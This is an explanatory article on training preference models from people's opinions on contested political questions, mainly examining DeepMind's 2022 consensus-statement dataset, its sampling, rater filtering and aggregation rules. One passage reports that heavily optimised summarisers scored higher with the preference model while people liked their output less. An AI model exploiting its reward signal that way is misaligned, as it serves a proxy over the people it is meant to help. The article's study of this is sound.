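# Collecting opinions on contested political questions to train preference models

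## What a preference model is, and what political disagreement changes

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two texts a person will prefer. It learns from records of people's choices or ratings, and it gives each text a single numerical score. Researchers also call it a reward model, because the score can serve as the reward in training a second model that generates text. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022.

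Developers mostly collect these judgements on everyday requests, where the better answer is the clearer or more useful one. Some research groups have collected them on public policy questions instead. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind asked people in Britain questions such as "Should we raise taxes on the rich?" and trained a preference model on their reactions to machine-written statements. The same mathematics applies to such questions, but several of its assumptions are much harder to defend.

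### How a model learns scores from comparisons

The usual training unit is the pairwise comparison, a record that one person saw texts A and B and preferred A. To get from such records to scores, researchers need a rule that connects the two, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every text has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of A winning is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how this turns into the form that programmers use, once each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score:

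P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose A scores 1.405 and B scores 1. The gap is 0.405, exp(−0.405) is about 0.667, and 1 / (1 + 0.667) is about 0.60, so the model predicts a 60% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 60%. A score therefore means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a preference model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training, and by whether its probabilities roughly match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

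The scorer is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a text into one number. At first those numbers are arbitrary. For each comparison, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores give to the person's actual choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.51 if the person chose A and 0.92 if they chose B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen texts relative to rejected ones. If 100 people see the same pair and 60 choose A, the average penalty is lowest when A's score is 0.405 higher than B's.

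The formula has no term for who made the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and comparisons are independent of each other and of the particular rater. These assumptions often fail in practice. For political questions, leaving out the rater is probably the most serious problem, because a prediction that A will be chosen 60% of the time fits a crowd in which everyone leans slightly towards A just as well as one in which 60% would always choose A and 40% never would.

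### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a preference model is to have it score several drafts from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it doesn't change the language model. In the OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) picked winners from batches of 8 to 512 drafts. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the winning drafts. Lambert puts the usual number at 10 to 30 or more drafts per request.

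Reinforcement learning is the more forceful option. The writing model produces a text, receives the score as its reward, and changes so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted from its starting point, partly because the preference model had been trained on only a narrow range of summaries and its scores could not be trusted far outside that range. They then varied the penalty to change how heavily the model was optimised. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but as optimisation increased they liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

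So a preference model is a stand-in for its raters, and whatever it gets wrong about them, training can magnify.

### Summarising an article and taxing the rich

In the OpenAI project, raters chose between short summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The instructions listed what to look for, with faithfulness to the post near the top. New raters practised on a shared set of examples. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

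Even so, agreement was moderate. On one well-studied subset, raters matched the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers matched each other 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) notes that in an earlier project the researchers had agreed with one another on only 60% of summaries. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cautions that human feedback is not a gold standard for summaries when the task is loosely defined. Summarising is therefore not a task with one right answer.

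Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed their choices. These were a few close colleagues discussing selected examples, so the figure may not hold for strangers. Still, it suggests that much of the original disagreement came from missed details, or from differences in weighting that a short conversation could settle. The researchers could go back to the post, and they shared an idea of what a summary is for.

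In answer to "Should we raise taxes on the rich?", one statement might argue for a higher top rate to pay for hospitals, and another for leaving rates alone so that investors stay. Raters have no original post to check these statements against. Two people can read both carefully, understand them fully, choose opposite ones, and make the same choices a week later. If a research team used the summary project's quality control here, training raters until they matched the researchers and dismissing those who did not, it would end up with a model of the researchers' political preferences.

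Stiennon and colleagues wrote that where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' own labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and that the raters should include people from the groups the technology affects.

Some disagreement in a dataset comes from mistakes and doesn't deserve the same respect. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate rating errors, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, from what they call human label variation, which is differences that careful people would stand by. They cite an analysis of two general-purpose preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Neither dataset was about politics, where the share of honest disagreement is probably at least as large.

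### Four choices behind every dataset

Anyone who collects political opinions to train a preference model has to decide which questions to ask, whom to ask, what those people should know when they answer, and what they should rate.

The choice of questions limits how much disagreement the data can contain. If nearly everyone is on the same side of a question, researchers can learn little from the ratings about how people disagree. They can check this by turning the question into a position statement, such as "We should raise taxes on the rich", and asking each member of a group whether they agree. A question is divisive for that group if at least one member agrees and at least one disagrees, so the same question may be divisive for one group of five but not for the next.

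Sampling is the choice of which people to ask. The population is everyone the data are meant to describe, such as all adults in the United Kingdom, and the sample is the people who answer. A convenience sample is made up of whoever is available, typically people who do small paid tasks on a crowdsourcing site. A representative sample matches the population on chosen traits such as age and region. Researchers can set quotas for these traits in advance or weight the answers afterwards. If people over 65 are 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts about double. Matching on age and region does not guarantee a match on political views, which are the focus here.

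Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend defining the population first, as survey researchers do. This wasn't necessary for the Reddit summaries. Of the raters who filled in an optional questionnaire, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. That mix may do little harm when the task is to shorten a post about a first date, but it would make no sense for a question about British railways. Outsiders can seldom check who the raters were for commercial models. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting this after 2022.

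The number of respondents matters as well as how they are selected. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that any claim to represent people's preferences must name the people, whether a whole population, a country or a subgroup, and they warn that results for narrower subgroups rest on fewer respondents. If 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen people prefer a statement, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. If the 60% comes from 25 people in one subgroup, the margin is about 19 points, so most of the subgroup as a whole may well not prefer the statement.

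### What "well-informed" can mean

The choice about knowledge is the easiest to blur, because the phrase "well-informed" can describe a question, a participant or a procedure.

Bakker and colleagues wanted questions "about which reasonable, well-informed people might legitimately disagree", meaning questions that more knowledge would not settle by itself. The phrase describes the questions and does not imply that the participants were well-informed. The instructions told participants not to look anything up.

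A study could instead recruit participants who already know the subject, such as economists for a question on tax. Its designers would need a knowledge test or some proof of training to verify that participants know it. The sample would also be less representative, since economists differ from the public in schooling and income, and quite possibly in what they want from a tax system.

Or the designers could first give ordinary participants balanced material on the question and time to weigh it. Only an answer given after such preparation is an informed opinion in the strict sense.

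If the model is meant to predict how the public will react to a statement, there is a good reason not to brief participants before they rate it. The public will mostly read the statement without a briefing, so briefed participants no longer represent them. But unbriefed answers mix values with factual mistakes. A person may oppose a higher top tax rate because she thinks the rich already pay twice as much as they do. Her rating records her opposition, but not how much of it would remain if she knew the correct figure. The better design seems to me to depend on whether the model is meant to forecast reactions or to help a group decide something, and a dataset collected for one purpose is weak evidence for the other.

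### What people rate

Participants can compare texts or rate them one at a time. Individual ratings are commonly Likert ratings, which are positions on an ordered scale, often with seven points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Lambert and others also use the term for scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An answer on such a scale shows which text the participant prefers and how strongly, but developers often reduce it to A or B before training.

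The instruction given to raters matters as much as the rating scale. A socialist may think a free-market statement is well written and still disagree with all of it, so they could rate it high for quality and low for agreement. Bakker and colleagues asked for the two ratings separately.

Researchers can turn Likert ratings into the pairs that Bradley–Terry training needs. For example, if someone gives A a 6 and B a 2, the pair records that they prefer A. This discards how strongly they prefer it and whether they agree with either text. Ratings of 7 and 1 produce the same record as ratings of 7 and 6, and so do ratings of 3 and 2, where the person disagrees with both texts. The lost information hardly matters for choosing between two drafts of an email, but it may matter more than anything else in the data for a statement that is supposed to speak for a group. Xu and colleagues add that comparisons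 tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking texts, and they advise collecting several kinds of feedback side by side.

The last decision, made at publication, is whether to release rater-level data, which keep each person's ratings separate. Many datasets offer only an average or a majority label. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, at first gave only the mean of its raters' scores and later added the individual ones. On a seven-point scale, five people who all answer 4 have the same mean as five people who answer 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7, so the mean alone doesn't show whether the raters were indifferent or divided.

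## DeepMind's 2022 dataset: writing the questions and collecting the opinions

DeepMind researchers wanted a language model that could read a small group's opinions on a political question and write a statement the whole group would endorse. To train it, they needed thousands of questions that people in Britain disagree about, and people willing to answer them in writing. Bakker and colleagues describe nearly every step of the collection, but they released neither the data nor the code, so outsiders have to judge the dataset from that description and a few printed examples. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call the system a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, DeepMind's later model for finding common ground. The questions and data for the Habermas Machine are public.

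### Turning 152 questions into 3,500

The researchers began by writing 152 questions themselves. Most started with "Should we" or "Should the government". Bakker and colleagues print ten of them, including whether to abandon the HS2 railway, whether to stop MPs having second jobs and whether to cut the BBC's subsidy.

The researchers used these questions as seeds for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla had not been trained to follow instructions and only continued the text it was given. To get a new question, they gave it a short description of a friendly, safe computer system that generates debate questions, followed by ten seeds drawn at random. They kept the first line of Chinchilla's continuation if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and was not already in the set. They repeated this with a new draw of ten seeds each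 time until they had 3,500 questions.

Much of the variety came from which ten seeds were drawn, since 152 seeds allow more than a quadrillion different sets of ten. Some came from nucleus sampling, in which the model picks each next word at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together held 80% of the probability. This excludes the strangest continuations. The researchers never added generated questions to the seeds, so later questions could not drift further from the original examples with each repetition. They also left the seeds out of the final dataset.

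Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this procedure puts an AI system in charge of the political agenda. Chinchilla did write the individual questions, but it was imitating a list that the researchers had written, and they then decided which of its questions to keep. The researchers therefore probably had most of the power over the agenda. This doesn't answer the complaint that the public had no say, since participants had no way to propose questions.

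### What the manual check removed

The researchers read all 3,500 questions and removed 578 of them, about one in six, which left 2,922. They excluded a question on any of seven grounds:

1. It was nonsensical or illogical.
2. It required technical jargon that the public is unlikely to know.
3. It seemed likely to provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, particularly where the discussion might affect protected groups differently.
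4. It proposed violence against a person or group.
5. It concerned a decision for another country or population to make.
6. It was too specific or too broad for reasonable disagreement.
7. It contained a false presupposition.

Only the sixth ground is about whether people would disagree, and the researchers applied it by reading each question before anyone had answered it. Later projects have tried firmer tests of whether a question is contested.

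The seventh was hard to apply thoroughly. The published examples include "Should we tax unhealthy foods and sugary drinks?" and "Should we ban plastic-based microbeads in cosmetic products?" Britain has taxed sugary soft drinks since 2018 and banned plastic microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics the same year. Neither question states anything false, but each could give the impression that no such law exists. A participant who answers yes may be asking for a new law or defending the current one.

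The third ground probably removed the most from the dataset. Bakker and colleagues list the protected groups by age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, pregnancy, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation, with nationality and ethnic origin counted under race. Britain's Equality Act protects the same characteristics. A broad reading of the rule could exclude questions on immigration, asylum, gender recognition and religious schools. The researchers published neither the rejected questions nor a count for each ground, so outsiders can't tell how broadly they read it. One of the printed seed questions is whether to adopt blasphemy laws, so the researchers did not avoid religion altogether when writing the seeds.

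The researchers had good reasons to filter the questions. In some sessions participants read one another's opinions, and the researchers were going to train a model on the results. If several members of a group wrote something hostile about an ethnic minority, a model built to find a statement they could all accept might repeat the hostility in milder words. But the preference model could not learn from the questions the filter removed. If these included many of the contested questions about immigration or gender, success on the remaining questions is weak evidence that the method would work on those subjects.

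DeepMind's researchers eventually allowed at least one such subject. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives questions from a later Habermas Machine assembly, including whether the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. The assembly had only nine questions, and researchers can prepare for trouble far more easily with nine than with thousands of machine-written ones.

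Participants in the 2022 sessions could press a button to report offensive content. Across all 746 groups, they pressed it nine times, and each time they said it was a mistake. This result is consistent with a filter that worked, but also with one that was much stricter than necessary.

### Sorting the questions by topic

The researchers wanted to test their models on topics that had not come up in training, so they needed to group the questions by topic. They first deleted phrases such as "should we" and "the UK", which carry no information about the topic. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder then converted each question into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings.

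K-means clustering finds groups of neighbouring points on that map. The program places a chosen number of centres, assigns each question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its questions, and repeats until the assignments settle. The number of centres has to come from the researchers. They tried every multiple of five from 5 to 300, with 100 random starts for each, and compared the results by silhouette score, which for a single question is:

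(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the question's average distance from the others in its own cluster, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the question clearly belongs in its cluster, and a score near 0 means it would fit about as well in the nearest other one. Bakker and colleagues found that the average score levelled off at 125 clusters, or about 23 questions per topic. One cluster is about smoking, another about prisons and another about plastics.

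The main text of the paper gives 110 clusters instead of 125. Slides from a 2023 talk on the project by Bakker and colleagues show 111 topics kept for training and 14 set aside, which add up to 125. The 110 is therefore probably a slight miscount of the topics kept for training.

To choose the 14 clusters, the researchers drew clusters at random until they had at least 300 questions. A single draw might have put most of the health topics on one side, so they made 1,000 splits this way and kept the one in which the average distance between topics was most similar on both sides. This produced a test set of 302 questions on new topics. They divided the other 2,620 questions into 2,320 for training and 300 for testing on familiar topics.

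The familiar-topic test is fairly easy, because the check for repeats let close paraphrases through. The smoking cluster contains both "Should the sale of cigarettes be banned?" and "Should we ban the sale of tobacco products altogether?" If one of these was in the training set and the other in the test set, the model had practically been trained on the test question. Results on the new topics are better evidence of how a model would handle an issue that has only just entered politics.

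### Four questions in an hour

Bakker and colleagues report 3,211 participants in 746 groups, of whom 1,524 contributed to the training data and 1,687 to the evaluations. (The slides give 3,545 in total.) All participants were in the UK and came through an online crowdsourcing site.

A session started with written instructions and a short multiple-choice test on them. Anyone who answered wrongly was corrected immediately and could still take part. Participants then waited in an online lobby until there were enough people to form a group of four or five. The group went through four rounds, each on a different question, in 45 minutes to an hour. The instructions mentioned five questions, so the researchers may have changed the number. In each round, participants wrote their opinions, waited up to two minutes while a model turned those opinions into candidate statements, and then rated the statements.

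Participants had five minutes to write each opinion, with the remaining time shown on the screen. An opinion had to be between 10 and 200 words long, and the researchers encouraged people to write three to ten sentences. Writing 200 words would have meant typing 40 words a minute without stopping to think, so the time limit restricted most people more than the word limit did. Because the rest of the group was waiting, the group moved on if someone ran out of time, and the model wrote its statements without that person's opinion.

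Participants could not paste text into the text box, and the instructions that Bakker and colleagues reproduce include the words "please do not look up other information". The researchers also told participants that they did not need to have a strong opinion. They wanted people's own views and were trying to keep out text copied from elsewhere, which in 2022 mostly meant websites rather than chatbots.

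Participants earned £15 an hour on average, and the study cost about £46,000 in total, or about £14 per person. If everyone finished four rounds, that is roughly £3.60 for each opinion and its ratings.

The researchers recruited new people for every session because they wanted to train and test on diverse opinions. As a result, each person gave only about four opinions, often on unrelated subjects, so a model can learn very little from the data about how someone's view on prisons relates to their view on taxes.

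There were also more questions than the participants could answer. The 1,524 people behind the training data can have formed at most 381 groups of four, and at four questions per group they can have answered at most 1,524 of the 2,320 training questions. So at least a third of the questions apparently never reached anyone, and many of the others may each have gone to only one group. This matters less for a preference model than for an opinion poll, because the model learns from the match between opinions and statements across all questions. But four or five answers are weak evidence of what the country thinks about any one question.

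### Should we lower the speed limit on roads?

Bakker and colleagues print three opinions on this question, each between 32 and 48 words long. They picked this example at random from the rounds that met certain conditions, including that the group disagreed. The first participant would keep the higher limits but wants some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second favours lower limits, arguing that fast driving adds to pollution, wears particles off tyres, kills people and hardly shortens journeys. The third thinks the limits are mostly fine and approves of the lower ones around local schools and parks.

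The model used these opinions to write a statement that current speed limits are appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near pedestrians and more education about the effects of driving too fast. The statement included the first participant's point about enforcement but left out the request for lower limits in towns. It also included the second participant's request for education, but not for lower limits.

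The first opinion shows why the researchers asked people to write their answers. This person agrees with "We should lower the speed limit on roads" for some roads and disagrees for others. The written answer makes that distinction available to any model given the text, whereas a single rating from 1 to 7 would have lost it.

### How informed the opinions are

Participants had no briefing and only five minutes to write, so their opinions were not informed in the strict sense. The second participant's claims about tyres and journey times may all be correct, but the procedure had no step for checking them.

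Some participants surely knew a good deal about some questions, but the data contain no measure of knowledge. A researcher cannot distinguish, for example, the answer of a driving instructor who has thought about speed limits for years from that of someone considering them for the first time.

Another printed example, on whether the government should subsidise house prices, illustrates what briefing material could have added. Three of the five participants were in favour, one said it depended on the budget, and one was opposed because prices settle by themselves and people should have a reason to save. None of them mentioned the standard economic objection that helping buyers pay more can push prices up when few new homes are for sale. They may have already heard it and been unimpressed, or reading it might have changed one or two participants' minds.

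The researchers wanted questions on which well-informed people might legitimately disagree, but the opinions they collected cannot show whether they succeeded. People may disagree only because some of them have the facts wrong, or may agree because nobody in the group has heard the best argument on the other side.

This may not have mattered much for the system DeepMind was building, since a tool that drafts statements for ordinary people has to start from what they already think. The ban on reading also made participants' situations more alike, because nobody could spend the five minutes copying arguments from a newspaper.

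### When a group counts as divided

Participants rated their agreement with the position statement on a seven-point scale before they saw any of the model's statements. According to the main text, they gave this rating before writing their opinions, but part of the appendix puts it after the writing, at the start of the rating phase. The order could have affected the answers, because spending five minutes defending a view may make a person surer of it.

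From these ratings Bakker and colleagues calculate a score called group internal agreement. They drop the neutral ratings of 4 and count the people who agree at all (ratings of 5, 6 or 7) and those who disagree at all (1, 2 or 3). With a for the first number and d for the second, the formula they print is:

(1/2 − a / (a + d)) × 2

They explain that a score of 1 means everyone is on the same side, whichever side that is, and that 0 means an even split. The printed formula does give 1 when all five people disagree. When all five agree, however, it gives (1/2 − 1) × 2, which is −1. Taking the absolute value corrects this, and the formula then simplifies to:

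group internal agreement = |a − d| / (a + d)

A group of five that splits four to one scores 0.6, and one that splits three to two scores 0.2. A question is divisive for a group if the group scores below 1.

The score ignores how strongly people feel. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 count as divisive although nobody is far from the middle, while 7, 7, 7, 7 and 4 do not. One careless click on the wrong side of neutral can also make a unanimous group count as divided. Only about 5% of the ratings were neutral, which the researchers take as a sign of relatively strong opinions, but the non-neutral ratings include mild ones such as "somewhat agree".

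By this measure, 50.6% of rounds were divisive in the evaluation sessions on familiar topics, and 37.1% were on new topics. These figures are low for questions meant to divide people, but they depend heavily on how small the groups were.

Suppose a share p of the public agrees with a position statement, everyone else disagrees with it, and each group of five is drawn at random from the public. All five members agree with the statement with probability p⁵ and all five disagree with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the group is unanimous with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. If the public splits 80:20, this is 0.328 + 0.0003, so about 33% of groups would be unanimous. For groups of four, the exponent is 4 instead of 5.

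| Split in the public | Unanimous groups of five | Unanimous groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 6% | 13% |
| 60:40 | 9% | 16% |
| 70:30 | 17% | 25% |
| 80:20 | 33% | 41% |
| 90:10 | 59% | 66% |

This makes the 50.6% hard to interpret. Groups of five would produce it if every question split the public about 87:13. They would also produce it if 54% of the questions split the public evenly and the other 46% did not divide it at all, in which case nearly half the questions would be useless for studying disagreement.

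Group size also explains part of the gap between familiar and new topics. Bakker and colleagues report that the familiar-topic sessions used groups of five and the new-topic sessions used groups of four. If one randomly chosen person left each group of five, a group split three to two would stay divided, and a group split four to one would become unanimous only if the lone dissenter left, which would happen one time in five. Even if every divided group had been split four to one, the divisive share would have fallen by no more than a fifth, from 50.6% to about 40.5%. Leaving aside the few neutral ratings, the smaller groups can account for at most 10 of the 13.5 percentage points. The rest could be chance, or the new topics may have been slightly less contested.

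Larger groups cause the opposite problem. In random groups of 25, a question that splits the public 95:5 would count as divisive 72% of the time. The percentage of divisive questions therefore can't be compared between datasets with different group sizes. Measuring how contested a question is in the country requires the split itself, estimated from many more than five people.

### Who the participants were

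The calculation above also assumes that groups are random draws from the public, which these were not. Bakker and colleagues list their narrow sample as a limitation. Every participant was in the UK, used a crowdsourcing site and could spend up to an hour online at the same time as several strangers. The researchers describe no quotas for age, region or party, and their appendix doesn't break down participants by any of these. If a question splits the country 50:50 but splits the site's users 80:20, the share of unanimous groups of five rises from 6% to 33%, so the question looks much less contested than it is.

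## DeepMind's 2022 dataset: turning ratings into a preference model

After a model had turned a group's opinions into candidate statements, participants saw the statements one at a time, with the question and their own opinion shown as a reminder. They rated how much they agreed with each statement and, separately, how well written it was. The researchers used the quality ratings to train the model that wrote the statements, and the agreement ratings to train the preference model that chose among them.

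### Agreement and quality

Both scales had seven points. The agreement scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the quality scale from "terrible quality" to "excellent quality". The instructions told participants to rate the writing regardless of how much they agreed with it, and described a high-quality statement as one that is clear and coherent and justifies its position. The last requirement makes the two scales slightly less distinct, because someone who rejects a position will often find its justification weak.

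To improve the writing model, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla on 3,880 statements with a mean quality rating above 5. (The paper's main text gives the threshold as 6.) They ignored agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the model to keep writing statements that took different sides. If it had written only one kind of compromise, the preference model would have had little variety to rank.

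One printed example has ratings from all four members of a group on the question "Should smoking be banned in the home?" Participant 3 wanted a ban. The others opposed one, although participant 4 wanted it around children. Four versions of the system each wrote a statement, and the agreement ratings were as follows:

| Statement, in short | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
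|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not in the home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Ban it in homes with children | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban it in the home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| It is a bad habit, but don't ban it in the home | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, three people who had just written that they opposed a ban disagreed with a statement opposing it, and the one person who wanted a ban agreed. They may have disliked how the statement was written, since it reported what a "citizen's jury" had thought, or they may have misread it. Participant 2 had written that smoking at home was none of the government's business, yet gave a 6 to banning it in homes with children. A preference model has to learn from ratings like these, which don't always follow from what people wrote.

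### Rating every statement twice

To check for careless ratings, the researchers had participants rate all the statements twice, each time in a different random order. They then measured how well each participant's two sets of ratings matched.

They used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches that would happen by luck. Someone who answers 5 nearly every time will repeat many answers without reading anything, so a simple count of matches would be too generous. The version they chose has linear weights, which means that a change of three points counts three times as much as a change of one:

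κ = 1 − (average change between the two ratings of a statement) / (average change if the second ratings were shuffled among the statements)

A kappa of 1 means the person repeated every rating exactly, and 0 means the match was no better than chance. Suppose someone rates six statements 7, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 2, then rates them again as 6, 6, 4, 2, 3 and 3. Three ratings moved by one point, so the average change is 0.5. Shuffling the second set at random would give an average change of 1.83, so kappa is 1 − 0.5 / 1.83, or 0.73.

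In early batches, the researchers saw two clusters of participants, divided at a score of about 0.6, so they kept only people who scored at least that much. This left 1,028 of the 1,524 training participants (67%) and 1,164 of the 1,687 evaluation participants (69%). They describe the threshold as fairly lenient and cite an article by McHugh for the convention that 0.6 separates "moderate" from "substantial" agreement. Such labels are arbitrary, and according to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh proposed a stricter scale on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate.

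### Whom the filter may have removed

The two clusters suggest that many of the people removed were answering more or less at random. But kappa also penalises people who rate all the statements similarly. Suppose a participant gives 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, and then 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The average change is only 0.33, smaller than in the earlier example, but shuffling would produce an average change of 0.28, so kappa is −0.2 and the participant fails. Ratings from a whole session would vary more than this, but someone who finds most statements fairly acceptable still has to be more consistent to pass than someone who loves half of them and hates the rest. Easily satisfied people are part of any group looking for common ground.

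People can also have good reasons to change a rating. A participant may give the first statement a 6, see a better one later, and give the first statement a 5 when it appears again.

Others may not have a settled opinion to repeat. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical chatbot answers ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 57% of these to non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference but had to give an answer, and another 32% to preferences constructed on the spot, which depend on which consideration comes to mind. These are the researchers' own judgements about a small number of cases. DeepMind's filter loses nothing by removing non-attitudes, but if it also removes people who are torn between two considerations, it makes the public look more decided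 than it is.

Such a filter can also change the result. In a separate dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters judged content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency across similar prompts, whereas DeepMind repeated identical statements, so the effect may not be the same size in DeepMind's data.

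Survey research gives another reason for concern. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) asked a randomly recruited German panel a question containing a hidden instruction to click on the panel's logo instead of answering. How often people followed it varied with their age, gender, education and device, and the researchers concluded that removing inattentive people would probably bias the sample. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* also reports that inattention is more common among young and less educated people.

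Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Both findings can be true, because reading instructions differs from giving stable ratings, and a repeat-rating test probably detects failures of both. Bakker and colleagues don't compare the participants they kept with those they removed, so we can't tell whether the filter changed the mix of ages, education levels or politics in an already narrow sample.

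### From ratings to pairs

In a training round, each participant rated six statements, which make 15 possible pairs. In the earlier example, with ratings of 7, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 2, one pair is a tie and five differ by a single point. The researchers dropped these six pairs and kept the other nine. In the nine they kept, the statements rated 7 and 6 each rank above those rated 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the statement rated 4 ranks above the one rated 2.

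They also tried dropping only exact ties. The stricter rule, which also dropped one-point differences, made training faster and the model more accurate, even on test data that included those differences. This makes sense if people's ratings of the same statement often change by a point or more between readings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a similar problem with comparisons of chatbot answers. Ten participants repeated their choices after three days, and the "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones.

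Dropping near-ties means the model learns mostly from people who saw large differences between the statements. The participant in the example contributes nine pairs, while someone whose ratings are all 4s and 5s contributes none, even if they pass the consistency check.

Two rounds of data collection produced 10,434 pairs, 6,639 in the first and 3,795 in the second. If all 1,028 reliable participants had rated six statements on each of four questions, there would have been 61,680 pairs. The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for validation, which would leave about 49,000. They therefore kept only about one pair in five or six, which suggests that participants rated most pairs of statements within a point of each other.

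The 10,434 pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would, because pairs can share ratings. The nine in the example all come from the same six ratings. In the second round, the preference model began to overfit, or memorise its training data, before it had gone through all the pairs once. The researchers stopped after that round because data collection was expensive and the improvement had been small.

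### One opinion at a time

The opinion-conditional preference model takes a question, one participant's written opinion and one statement, and scores how much that participant is likely to agree with the statement. During training, it scores both statements in a pair with the same opinion, and the difference between the scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The ordinary formula doesn't account for who is rating. Here the opinion represents the rater, so the same statement can score high for someone who wants a smoking ban and low for someone who doesn't.

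The writing model takes the whole group's opinions as input together, while the preference model takes them one at a time because each rating belongs to one person. This also lets the preference model handle groups of any size and gives the researchers a prediction for each member, which they can combine however they like.

Bakker and colleagues compared the preference model with six simple methods, including always choosing the longer statement and choosing the one that shared the most words with the opinion. The model predicted people's choices better than any of them. The second round of data raised its accuracy by about 1%. Bakker and colleagues did not report results for a preference model that saw the question and the statement but no opinion. That comparison would have shown how much of the model's accuracy came from using the opinion and how much came from learning which statements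 people generally like.

### Combining the predictions

To choose a statement for a group, the system wrote 16 candidates and predicted every member's score for each. An aggregation rule then turned the members' scores into one number per candidate, and the highest number won. The researchers took their rules from welfare economics, where a social welfare function combines individual wellbeing into a measure for society. With uᵢ as the score of person i and n as the number of people, the formula is:

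W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At 0, W is the ordinary mean, which economists call the utilitarian rule. As α grows, low scores count for more and W approaches the lowest score in the group. That limit is the egalitarian rule, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so W is instead the nth root of the product of all n scores. This is the Bernoulli–Nash rule, which gives the same ranking as the product itself.

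Suppose the model predicts scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 for statement A, and 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 for statement B:

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.4 | A |
| Product | 1,296 | 1,600 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | B |

Four people like statement A very much and the fifth strongly opposes it, while nobody is very unhappy with statement B. The choice switches from A to B at an α of about 0.82.

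The researchers expected the choice of rule to matter, and they tested this by having the system choose statements under each of the three rules. If the rules had worked as intended, the statements chosen for their mean would have had the highest mean in people's actual ratings, those chosen for their minimum the highest minimum, and so on. None had the expected advantage. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one of nine comparisons, and that result went the wrong way. The statements chosen by the mean had a higher minimum than those chosen by the minimum. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

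Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already raised the lowest ratings, so the three rules led to similar outcomes. The smoking example fits this, since the statement against a ban in the home had the highest mean and product and tied with one other for the highest minimum.

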